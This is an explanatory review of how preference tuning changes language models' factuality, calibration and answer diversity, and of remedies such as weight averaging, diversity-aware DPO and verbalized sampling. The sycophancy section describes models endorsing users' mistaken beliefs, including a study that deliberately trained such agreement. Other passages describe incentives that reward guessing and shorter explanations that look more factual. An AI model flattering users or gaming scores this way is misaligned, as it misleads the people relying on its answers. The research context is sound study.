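Plain DPO made five of the seven models worse, by 0.8 to 5.6 points, but it helped Qwen3 so much that the average rate was 22% both before and after. F-DPO lowered the average to about 12%, although the smaller Gemma model was still worse than before tuning.

All seven models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results show only what a further round of preference training does. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so some of F-DPO's gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. As a partial check, on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the largest model picked the true answer 58.5% of the time after F-DPO, up from 50%.

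Shorter answers can make a model look more factual than it is. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to judge whether posts broke the company's rules, giving an explanation before each verdict. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, largely because the explanations contained fewer statements to check, even though the models' grasp of the rules and the posts had not improved.

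### Agreeing with the user

A model that can produce the right answer may not give it when the user believes something else, a behavior called *sycophancy*. Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in assistants from several companies. The preference data was a likely source, because raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one.

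An ordinary quiz can't detect this kind of error because its questions don't reveal what the user thinks. The model's knowledge may be intact, and it may answer correctly when the same question is worded neutrally.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether training a model to agree would also make its confidence match its accuracy less well on neutral questions. The training gave Qwen3-8B one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, took one away for contradicting it, and added a bonus for words that express certainty. After 750 training steps, the model's calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103 and its accuracy had fallen from 55.6% to 54.9%, but both changes were well within the noise.

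Calibration didn't collapse, despite the paper's title. The training may have been too weak, since Qwen3-8B had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before it. A calibration score on neutral questions also doesn't measure how often the trained model would give in to a mistaken user.

### Calibration before and after tuning

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, before and after post-training. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after post-training. The two versions scored almost the same on exams, so GPT-4 seems to have kept its knowledge while its probabilities became less reliable.

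A reward for right answers is enough to make a model overconfident. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the model gives one answer a 60% probability and another 40%, and each is right that often. The model is then perfectly calibrated. If it picks answers according to those probabilities, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always picks the likelier answer, it will be right 60% of the time, so training pushes it toward that answer. At the optimum under a KL penalty with β at 0.1, that answer's probability rises to about 92%. The model is now right 58% of the time, up from 52%, but it is badly overconfident because the answer it favors is still right only 60% of the time.

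This assumes that training can't teach the model which answer is right in each case. If it could, the extra confidence would be justified.

#### Errors at 95% confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues (*The Alignment Paradox*, 2026) measured overconfidence in five pairs of base and aligned models, using 22,267 trivia questions. They defined a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers at or above that level.

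| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, aligned | Right when confident, base | Right when confident, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

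Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after alignment, partly because aligned models are confident more often overall. Mistral's confident right answers also increased, from 2,378 to 4,133. For someone who wants to accept confident answers and check the rest, the share of confident answers that are wrong matters more than the count. That share was about one in 25 for the base version of Mistral and one in four for the aligned version.

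The study's figures conflict on whether the aligned models were also wrong more often. In the main results, accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points after tuning. In the appendix, it rises by about 12 points for both Mistral and Llama 3.1 on the same two sets of questions. The counts of confident errors also differ somewhat between the main results and the appendix, but they rise roughly tenfold or more in both.

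Some of the overconfidence comes from the chat format. The base models got two worked examples, while the aligned models got only their usual chat template. Huang and colleagues also tried three aligned models with a plain question and no template. Without the template, the increase in confident errors was 51% as large as with it for Mistral, 34% for Qwen3 and 15% for an earlier Llama 3 model. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the effect, but for two of the three models the template seems to matter more. The plain prompt also left out the worked examples, so it still didn't match the base models' prompt.

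Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention a finding that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as a user's.

#### Which stage does it?

Huang and colleagues tested Tulu 3 after each stage of tuning. The base model made 63 confident errors, and the number rose to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. The model's confident answers also became less reliable at every stage. The share that were right fell from 96% in the base model to 92% after SFT, 88% after DPO and 87% after RLVR, with the largest drop at SFT.

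A model can also become both surer and less accurate if preference training goes on too long. When Huang and colleagues ran ten passes of DPO on an aligned Mistral model, its accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 42.9% after the tenth, while confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,137. Ten passes is a lot, though; Zephyr's developers, who also built on Mistral, used three.

Comparisons between stages are fair only if the answers are about equally long, as they were for Tulu. Zephyr's SFT version made 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for its base model, but its wrong answers averaged about 12 tokens instead of 3. A full sentence contains ordinary words that other words could easily have replaced, and these lower the average probability even when the model assigns a very high probability to the name at the end.

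Token probabilities are also a poor guide when a model reasons before it answers. In Meta's moderation models, the reasoning usually determined the verdict before the model wrote it, so the verdict's probability was close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues sampled several chains of reasoning for the same post and averaged the results to get a more useful estimate.

### Do varied answers show that a model is unsure?

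Sampling is also a common way to estimate a model's confidence without token probabilities. A model that gives the same answer all ten times it is asked a question is presumably surer than one whose answers differ. Tuning could make this method unreliable by making the model repeat itself even when it is wrong.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base and aligned versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 200 TruthfulQA questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and Liu grouped similar answers. The base model's answers formed an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the aligned model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into a single group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the aligned model. Grouping answers can't detect errors on those questions, because the result is the same whether the repeated answer is right or wrong.

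However, Liu's main method groups answers by spelling. It puts two answers in the same group if at least 40% of the distinct pairs of neighboring characters found in either answer appear in both. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" share 14 of 26 pairs (54%), so they are grouped together. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" share only 7 of 20 (35%), so they are not. The method would therefore make a model look certain if it alternated between two cities in one fixed sentence, and unsure if it gave the same city in several styles.

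The results also depend on how long the answers can be. When Liu raised the limit from 40 tokens to 200 on 50 of the questions, the aligned model's average rose from 3.02 groups to 8.30, although its knowledge was the same. Longer answers leave more room for differences in wording. Some repetition remained, since 8% of the questions still produced a single group, compared with about none for the base model.

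Other ways of grouping the answers give very different results. When Liu used models that check whether two answers imply each other, all ten answers fell into one group for only 6 to 9% of the 200 questions. The earlier range for the full set of 790 questions also depends on the method, since comparing spelling gave 40% and comparing embeddings gave 79%.

A useful uncertainty measure separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often score this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For the aligned model, grouping answers by spelling scored 0.55 and grouping them by implication scored 0.51. The average unpredictability of the next token, which needs only one answer, scored slightly higher, at 0.60. The variety in the base model's answers isn't obviously more informative, because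 a count of about nine on nearly every question doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones either.

The two kinds of measurement gave very different results for Tulu 3. In Huang and colleagues' test, its confident errors rose from 63 to 852 during tuning. In Liu's, the number of groups hardly changed, from 9.46 for the base model to 9.31 after all the stages. The tests used different questions, and the trivia answers were only about three tokens long. But if the number of groups hardly changes when confidence changes so much, it mostly reflects variety of wording.

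Asking an aligned model the same question again is a weak check on a short factual answer. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions that aligned models had got confidently wrong, and the same false name recurred for 68% of the errors. They also report that grouping answers by meaning separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for aligned models.

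### Why declining rarely pays

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual scoring rules encourage models to guess. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarize the argument, most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

A penalty for errors changes when a model should answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

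On a hypothetical 100-question test, two models each reliably get 60 questions right and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without a penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

On an ordinary leaderboard, the model that made 30 false statements would rank first. A developer who uses such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses. RLVR can build the same incentive into training if the program that checks answers gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else.

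The argument explains why models too rarely decline to answer. It doesn't fully explain overconfidence, because a model could guess every time and still report only 25% confidence. The usual scoring would neither penalize nor reward it for doing so.

Telling a model to admit doubt doesn't work well once its confidence no longer matches its accuracy. When Huang and colleagues added such an instruction to the prompt of an aligned Llama 3 model, its confident errors fell only from 324 to 306. Most of the answers it gave up were correct, and it kept just 65% of its right answers.

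Newer models may be better calibrated, but their developers publish little that would show it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports cover dozens of tests of ability and safety, but none includes a calibration result.

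## Can the losses be reduced, and at what price?

Developers can recover some of what a model loses in tuning, often with little or no extra compute, but they usually give up some of what the tuning was meant to achieve. In one case, mixing a tenth of the base model back into an assistant cut its calibration error by two-thirds but cut its score for following instructions by almost half.

### Averaging the weights

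The simplest way to reduce the losses is to combine two versions of the same model. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters and public pretraining text. They first trained the model with ordinary SFT, then for most of their experiments used a basic form of RLHF in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on the chosen answers.

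As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. These losses are relative to the SFT model, so they exclude any losses caused by SFT itself.

The remedy is a weighted average of every number in the two networks:

new weight = (1 − α) × weight before RLHF + α × weight after RLHF

If a weight was 0.40 before RLHF and 0.50 afterwards, α = 0.2 gives a merged weight of 0.42. The result is a single model of the usual size, so running it takes no extra compute.

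Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping the training early, penalizing changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and several other methods. All of them reduced the tax but gave up some reward. Averaging kept more ability at a given level of reward than nearly all the other methods. It also beat a stronger KL penalty in the PPO runs.

Its closest alternative was replaying pretraining text during RLHF, much as OpenAI did with PPO-ptx. Replay worked better on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Those 1.6 billion tokens of replayed text were only about 0.1% of the original pretraining data, so many abilities probably had few examples in the sample.

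#### Why the layers differ

Lin and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging with a simplified mathematical model. Each network relies on a set of features, or internal signals that help with a task, and any feature can fail on a given input. Suppose that two networks use n features each and have m of them in common. If they do the same task, their average is as accurate as one network with

2n²/(n + m)

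features. With 20 features each and no overlap, that is 40. With 10 in common it is about 27, and with all 20 in common averaging gains nothing. It also gains nothing if the tasks are unrelated, because one network's features then carry no information about the other's task.

The early layers of a language model perform functions that almost every task needs, such as representing words, while later layers are more specialized. Averaging should therefore help most in the early layers. To test this, the researchers split the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the test scores. Averaging either of the other groups gave different trade-offs.

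They then gave each group its own α and kept the mean of the three fixed. They fitted these three values to about 2,000 of the tuned model's highest-scoring answers, which takes very little compute. With six or nine groups the results were slightly worse, probably because the extra freedom improved the reward but weakened other abilities.

This version also slightly improved Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The comparison doesn't include Zephyr's scores before DPO, so it is unclear what share of the losses from DPO the method recovered.

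Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they found reduced the tax without lowering the reward. As written, the formula would then keep only a fifth of what RLHF changed. It would be odd for so little tuning to preserve the whole reward, so anyone using this setting would first need to check which model the 0.2 applies to.

### Averaging with the base model

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged aligned models with their base models, which undoes part of SFT as well. They mainly wanted to repair calibration. On graduate-level science questions, tuning had raised the average confidence of Google's Gemma 3 models from about 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy.

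The table gives results for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Accuracy and calibration error were measured on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. The instructions are ones a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

| Share of aligned model | Exam accuracy | Calibration error | Instructions followed | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 49.4% | 0.04 | 20.3% | 24.9% |
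| 50% | 51.9% | 0.22 | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| 80% | 50.6% | 0.31 | 75.6% | 62.2% |
| 90% | 49.8% | 0.34 | 77.6% | 63.1% |
| 100% (aligned) | 47.8% | 0.48 | 80.6% | 63.1% |

Hu and colleagues suggest an even split as a good default. It beats both original models on the exam, and its calibration error is less than half the aligned model's. But it follows only 52% of instructions, so it would be a poor assistant. The 90% mixture is a much better compromise. It cuts the calibration error by 29% and gains two points on the exam, but loses three points on instructions and none on mathematics.

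Other models paid more for the same treatment. These are the results when 90% of the mixture came from the aligned model:

| Model | Calibration error, aligned | Calibration error, mixture | Instructions followed, aligned | Instructions followed, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.34 | 80.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.53 | 0.43 | 77.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.45 | 0.28 | 71.4% | 56.8% |
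| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.06 | 73.0% | 39.2% |

The loss in instruction following is also hard to predict within one model. With plain averaging, Qwen followed 50% of instructions at an even split but only 33% when the aligned share rose to 60%. A developer would have to test each mixture before using it.

Safety declined even in a model that kept following instructions. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language where a higher score is safer, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma fell from 86.4 to 58.2 when a tenth of the base model was mixed back in. Qwen fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its base model's 60.3. Hu and colleagues argue that a mixture is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures don't fully support this, since every Qwen mixture scored slightly below the base model on ToxiGen. Even if it were true, the argument wouldn't help a company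 that has to answer for its assistant's behavior.

Averaging can also restore some variety. On part of the NoveltyBench test, some mixtures of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma gave answers that were both useful and varied. In a test of how well models predict groups' responses to surveys and experiments, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the aligned model and 7.7 for the base model. This result is encouraging for researchers who use language models in place of human subjects, but it doesn't show that averaging would fix the errors in strategic games.

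Larger models gained more accuracy, with the two biggest Gemma models improving by more than four points and the smallest by very little. Hu and colleagues think that tuning moves a model into a narrow region of weights where it is overconfident, and that averaging moves it back toward a broader one. They have no formal theory of why an averaged model can outperform both of the models it combines. Extending the line between those two models past the aligned one made everything worse.

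### Rewarding rare but good answers

Weight averaging happens after the narrowing. A developer can also try to prevent it by changing what the training rewards.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) changes how preference pairs are chosen for DPO, to keep the model's answers varied. The model writes a pool of answers to each prompt, and a reward threshold divides them into good and bad. The preferred answer is the good one that differs most from the others, and the rejected answer is the bad one that differs least. The training algorithm is the same as in ordinary DPO.

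Suppose that a model writes six metaphors for time (the scores are invented):

| Metaphor | Reward | Ordinary choice | Diversity-aware choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A river, well put | 0.90 | Preferred | |
| A river, well put | 0.85 | | |
| A librarian who misfiles the days | 0.75 | | Preferred |
| A river, clumsily put | 0.40 | | Rejected |
| A river, clumsily put | 0.35 | | |
| A sandwich | 0.10 | Rejected | |

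Pairing the best and worst answers teaches the model to write more about rivers and avoid anything odd. The diversity-aware pair teaches it that an unusual comparison can be good and a familiar one bad. *Diverse Preference Optimization* aims to make all high-reward answers about equally likely.

The method lowers average quality by design, since the preferred answer here scores 0.75 rather than 0.90. It also carries over any bias in the reward model. If the reward model gives higher scores to familiar text, as human judges seem to, the librarian may never score above the threshold.

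Larger pools take more training compute. By the earlier rules of thumb, writing and scoring an answer takes 4N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, and training on a pair takes 8N per token in each answer. If all answers have the same length, a pool of two takes 24N operations per token of answer length and a pool of 16 takes 80N, about 3.3 times as much. That is still tiny compared with pretraining, and the finished model needs no more compute to run.

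Reinforcement learning can reward variety, for example by multiplying an answer's quality score by the share of the other answers in its group that express a different idea. Suppose three of four answers are about rivers and each has a quality of 0.9. Only one of the other three answers differs from each river answer, so each gets a reward of 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. The fourth answer, about a librarian, has a quality of 0.7 and keeps all of it because the other three are different. Multiplying is safer than adding a bonus for variety, because an answer with zero quality gets no reward however strange it is.

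The advantage of a rare idea shrinks as it becomes common, so this reward pushes the model toward a balance. With only these two ideas and a large group, both earn the same reward when 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%, of the answers are about rivers. Under the ordinary reward, the model would do best to write about rivers every time. The extra work is deciding which answers share an idea. A group of 16 contains 120 pairs, but a small classifier or a comparison of embeddings can handle them with little compute.

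GX-Chen and colleagues' adjusted reward for random numbers is evidence that this approach can work on a very simple task. A creative task is harder because someone has to decide which answers are equally good.

#### Would more varied examples be enough?

Fortier and colleagues doubt that developers can avoid these losses by putting more varied answers into the SFT data. In their experiments, adding one example of a topic's most common metaphor led the model to use it in 48 to 92% of answers, while adding one example of the sixth most common metaphor led the model to use it in only 1 to 12%. Varied data may still work if it contains enough repetition, since several copies were enough to teach the model even the sandwich metaphor.

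It is also hard to know in advance which preferences need correcting. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that how often a comparison appears in the pretraining text doesn't by itself predict whether the model will converge on it.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users can get more variety without changing the model. In *verbalized sampling*, from the paper of that name by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, the user asks for a list with probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. A request for a single joke tends to produce the model's most likely joke, while a list also includes alternatives. Asking for probabilities prompts the model to describe the range of possible jokes instead of sampling from it. This could help because, as some earlier evidence suggests, tuned models can describe a distribution correctly even when they are bad at sampling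 from it.

The probabilities may not be essential. In the NoveltyBench experiments, asking a model for a different answer each time was enough to match the variety of human writers, so putting the answers in one conversation probably provides much of the benefit.

The extra inference compute this takes depends on how many answers the user wants. If each answer has 100 tokens and its probability takes another five, a list of five answers takes 525 tokens. A user who wants all five would otherwise have made five requests and received 500 tokens, so the list takes 5% more compute, or less if we count the saving from reading the prompt only once. A user who wants one answer would otherwise have received 100 tokens, so the list takes 425% more.

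A person who wants one answer also has to avoid always taking the first item, which is likely to be the usual favorite. Software can pick an item at random instead. Weighting the choice by the stated probabilities keeps common answers common, while giving every item an equal chance produces more variety but also more weak answers. With either method, thousands of users who each want one slogan would no longer all get the same one.

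### Why a higher temperature recovers little

The most obvious remedy is to increase the sampling temperature, T. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. This takes no extra compute.

However, it can't distinguish an unusual good word from a wrong one. Suppose an aligned model assigns a probability of 97% to the most likely next word, 0.9% to each of three good alternatives, and the remaining 0.3% equally to 30,000 unsuitable words.

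| | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite | 97% | 90.4% | 55.8% |
| Three good alternatives, together | 2.7% | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| Unsuitable words, together | 0.3% | 4.1% | 36.8% |

The good alternatives gain a few points, but the unsuitable words gain far more because there are so many of them. If every step of a 100-token answer were like this, the chance of avoiding all unsuitable words would be 74% at a temperature of 1 and under 2% at 1.2. Real models don't spread their leftover probability so evenly, but they have the same problem.

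Developers often remove the unlikely words first, for example by keeping only the most likely ones that together make up 90% of the probability. Here that would leave only the most likely word, removing the good alternatives along with the bad ones. Temperature also works on tokens, not ideas, so it may change "time is a river" to "time is a flowing river" long before it produces a different comparison.

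Temperature works better on calibration. The overconfident model in the earlier example gave 92% confidence to an answer that was right 60% of the time. A temperature of about 6, applied only to the reported confidence, lowers the 92% to 60%. But the same setting would make the model's confidence far too low on questions where 92% was justified. Hu and colleagues point out that this method therefore needs labeled examples for each task, and that it can never improve accuracy because it doesn't change how the answers are ranked.

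### Letting the base and aligned models write together

The last method, which Yang calls BACO (base-aligned collaboration), uses both models for every answer. A router decides whether the base model or the aligned model supplies each token. The base model's tokens make the text more varied, while the aligned model keeps it on task. Changing the router's threshold shifts the balance between variety and quality.

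According to Yang, BACO gives better combinations of variety and quality than adjusting a single model, where raising the temperature increases variety but sharply reduces quality. BACO's answers to the open-ended requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* study were also less similar to one another. However, its answers can stop too early.

BACO needs no training, but it roughly doubles inference compute, as best-of-2 does. A router that compares the two models' probabilities has to run both for every token, which takes 4N operations instead of 2N. Even if the router runs only one model at a time, the other has to process the text it missed before it can take over. The weights also need twice the memory, 280 gigabytes for two 70-billion-parameter models instead of 140 for one. The wait for an answer need not double, because the two models can run on separate GPUs.

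### Which remedy for which loss?

| Remedy | New training | Extra inference compute | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights | None | 0% | Instruction following and safety, by very different amounts |
| Preference pairs that favor rare, good answers | DPO with a larger pool of answers | 0% | Some average quality |
| Reward for quality and variety | Reinforcement learning | 0% | Some average quality |
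| List of five answers | None | 5% for all five, 425% for one | Little, if the user wants a list |
| Higher temperature | None | 0% | Coherence |
| Base and aligned models together | None | About 100% | Twice the memory |

Weight averaging is a good first thing to try for lost test scores or poor calibration, because a developer can produce and test several mixtures in less time than one new training run takes. The results on toxic language are a good reason to repeat the safety tests before releasing a mixture. A factuality-aware version of DPO, such as F-DPO, is a more direct way to reduce false statements, but it needs new training and labels that show which answers are true.

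A user who wants ideas to choose from can make up for lost variety by asking for a list. A company that serves one answer each to millions of people has more reason to change the training, because it pays for that once. If training costs $100,000 and running the assistant costs $1 million a month, a method that doubles the running cost becomes more expensive than the training after three days.

There is little evidence on large recent models. Hu and colleagues tested averaging on models with up to 27 billion parameters, and GX-Chen and colleagues tested their adjusted reward on a model with 3 billion. Repeatedly asking for a different answer worked on the leading commercial assistants of 2024 and early 2025, which newer models have replaced. Both averaging and BACO require the base model's weights, so only the developers of the best commercial assistants can use them on those models.
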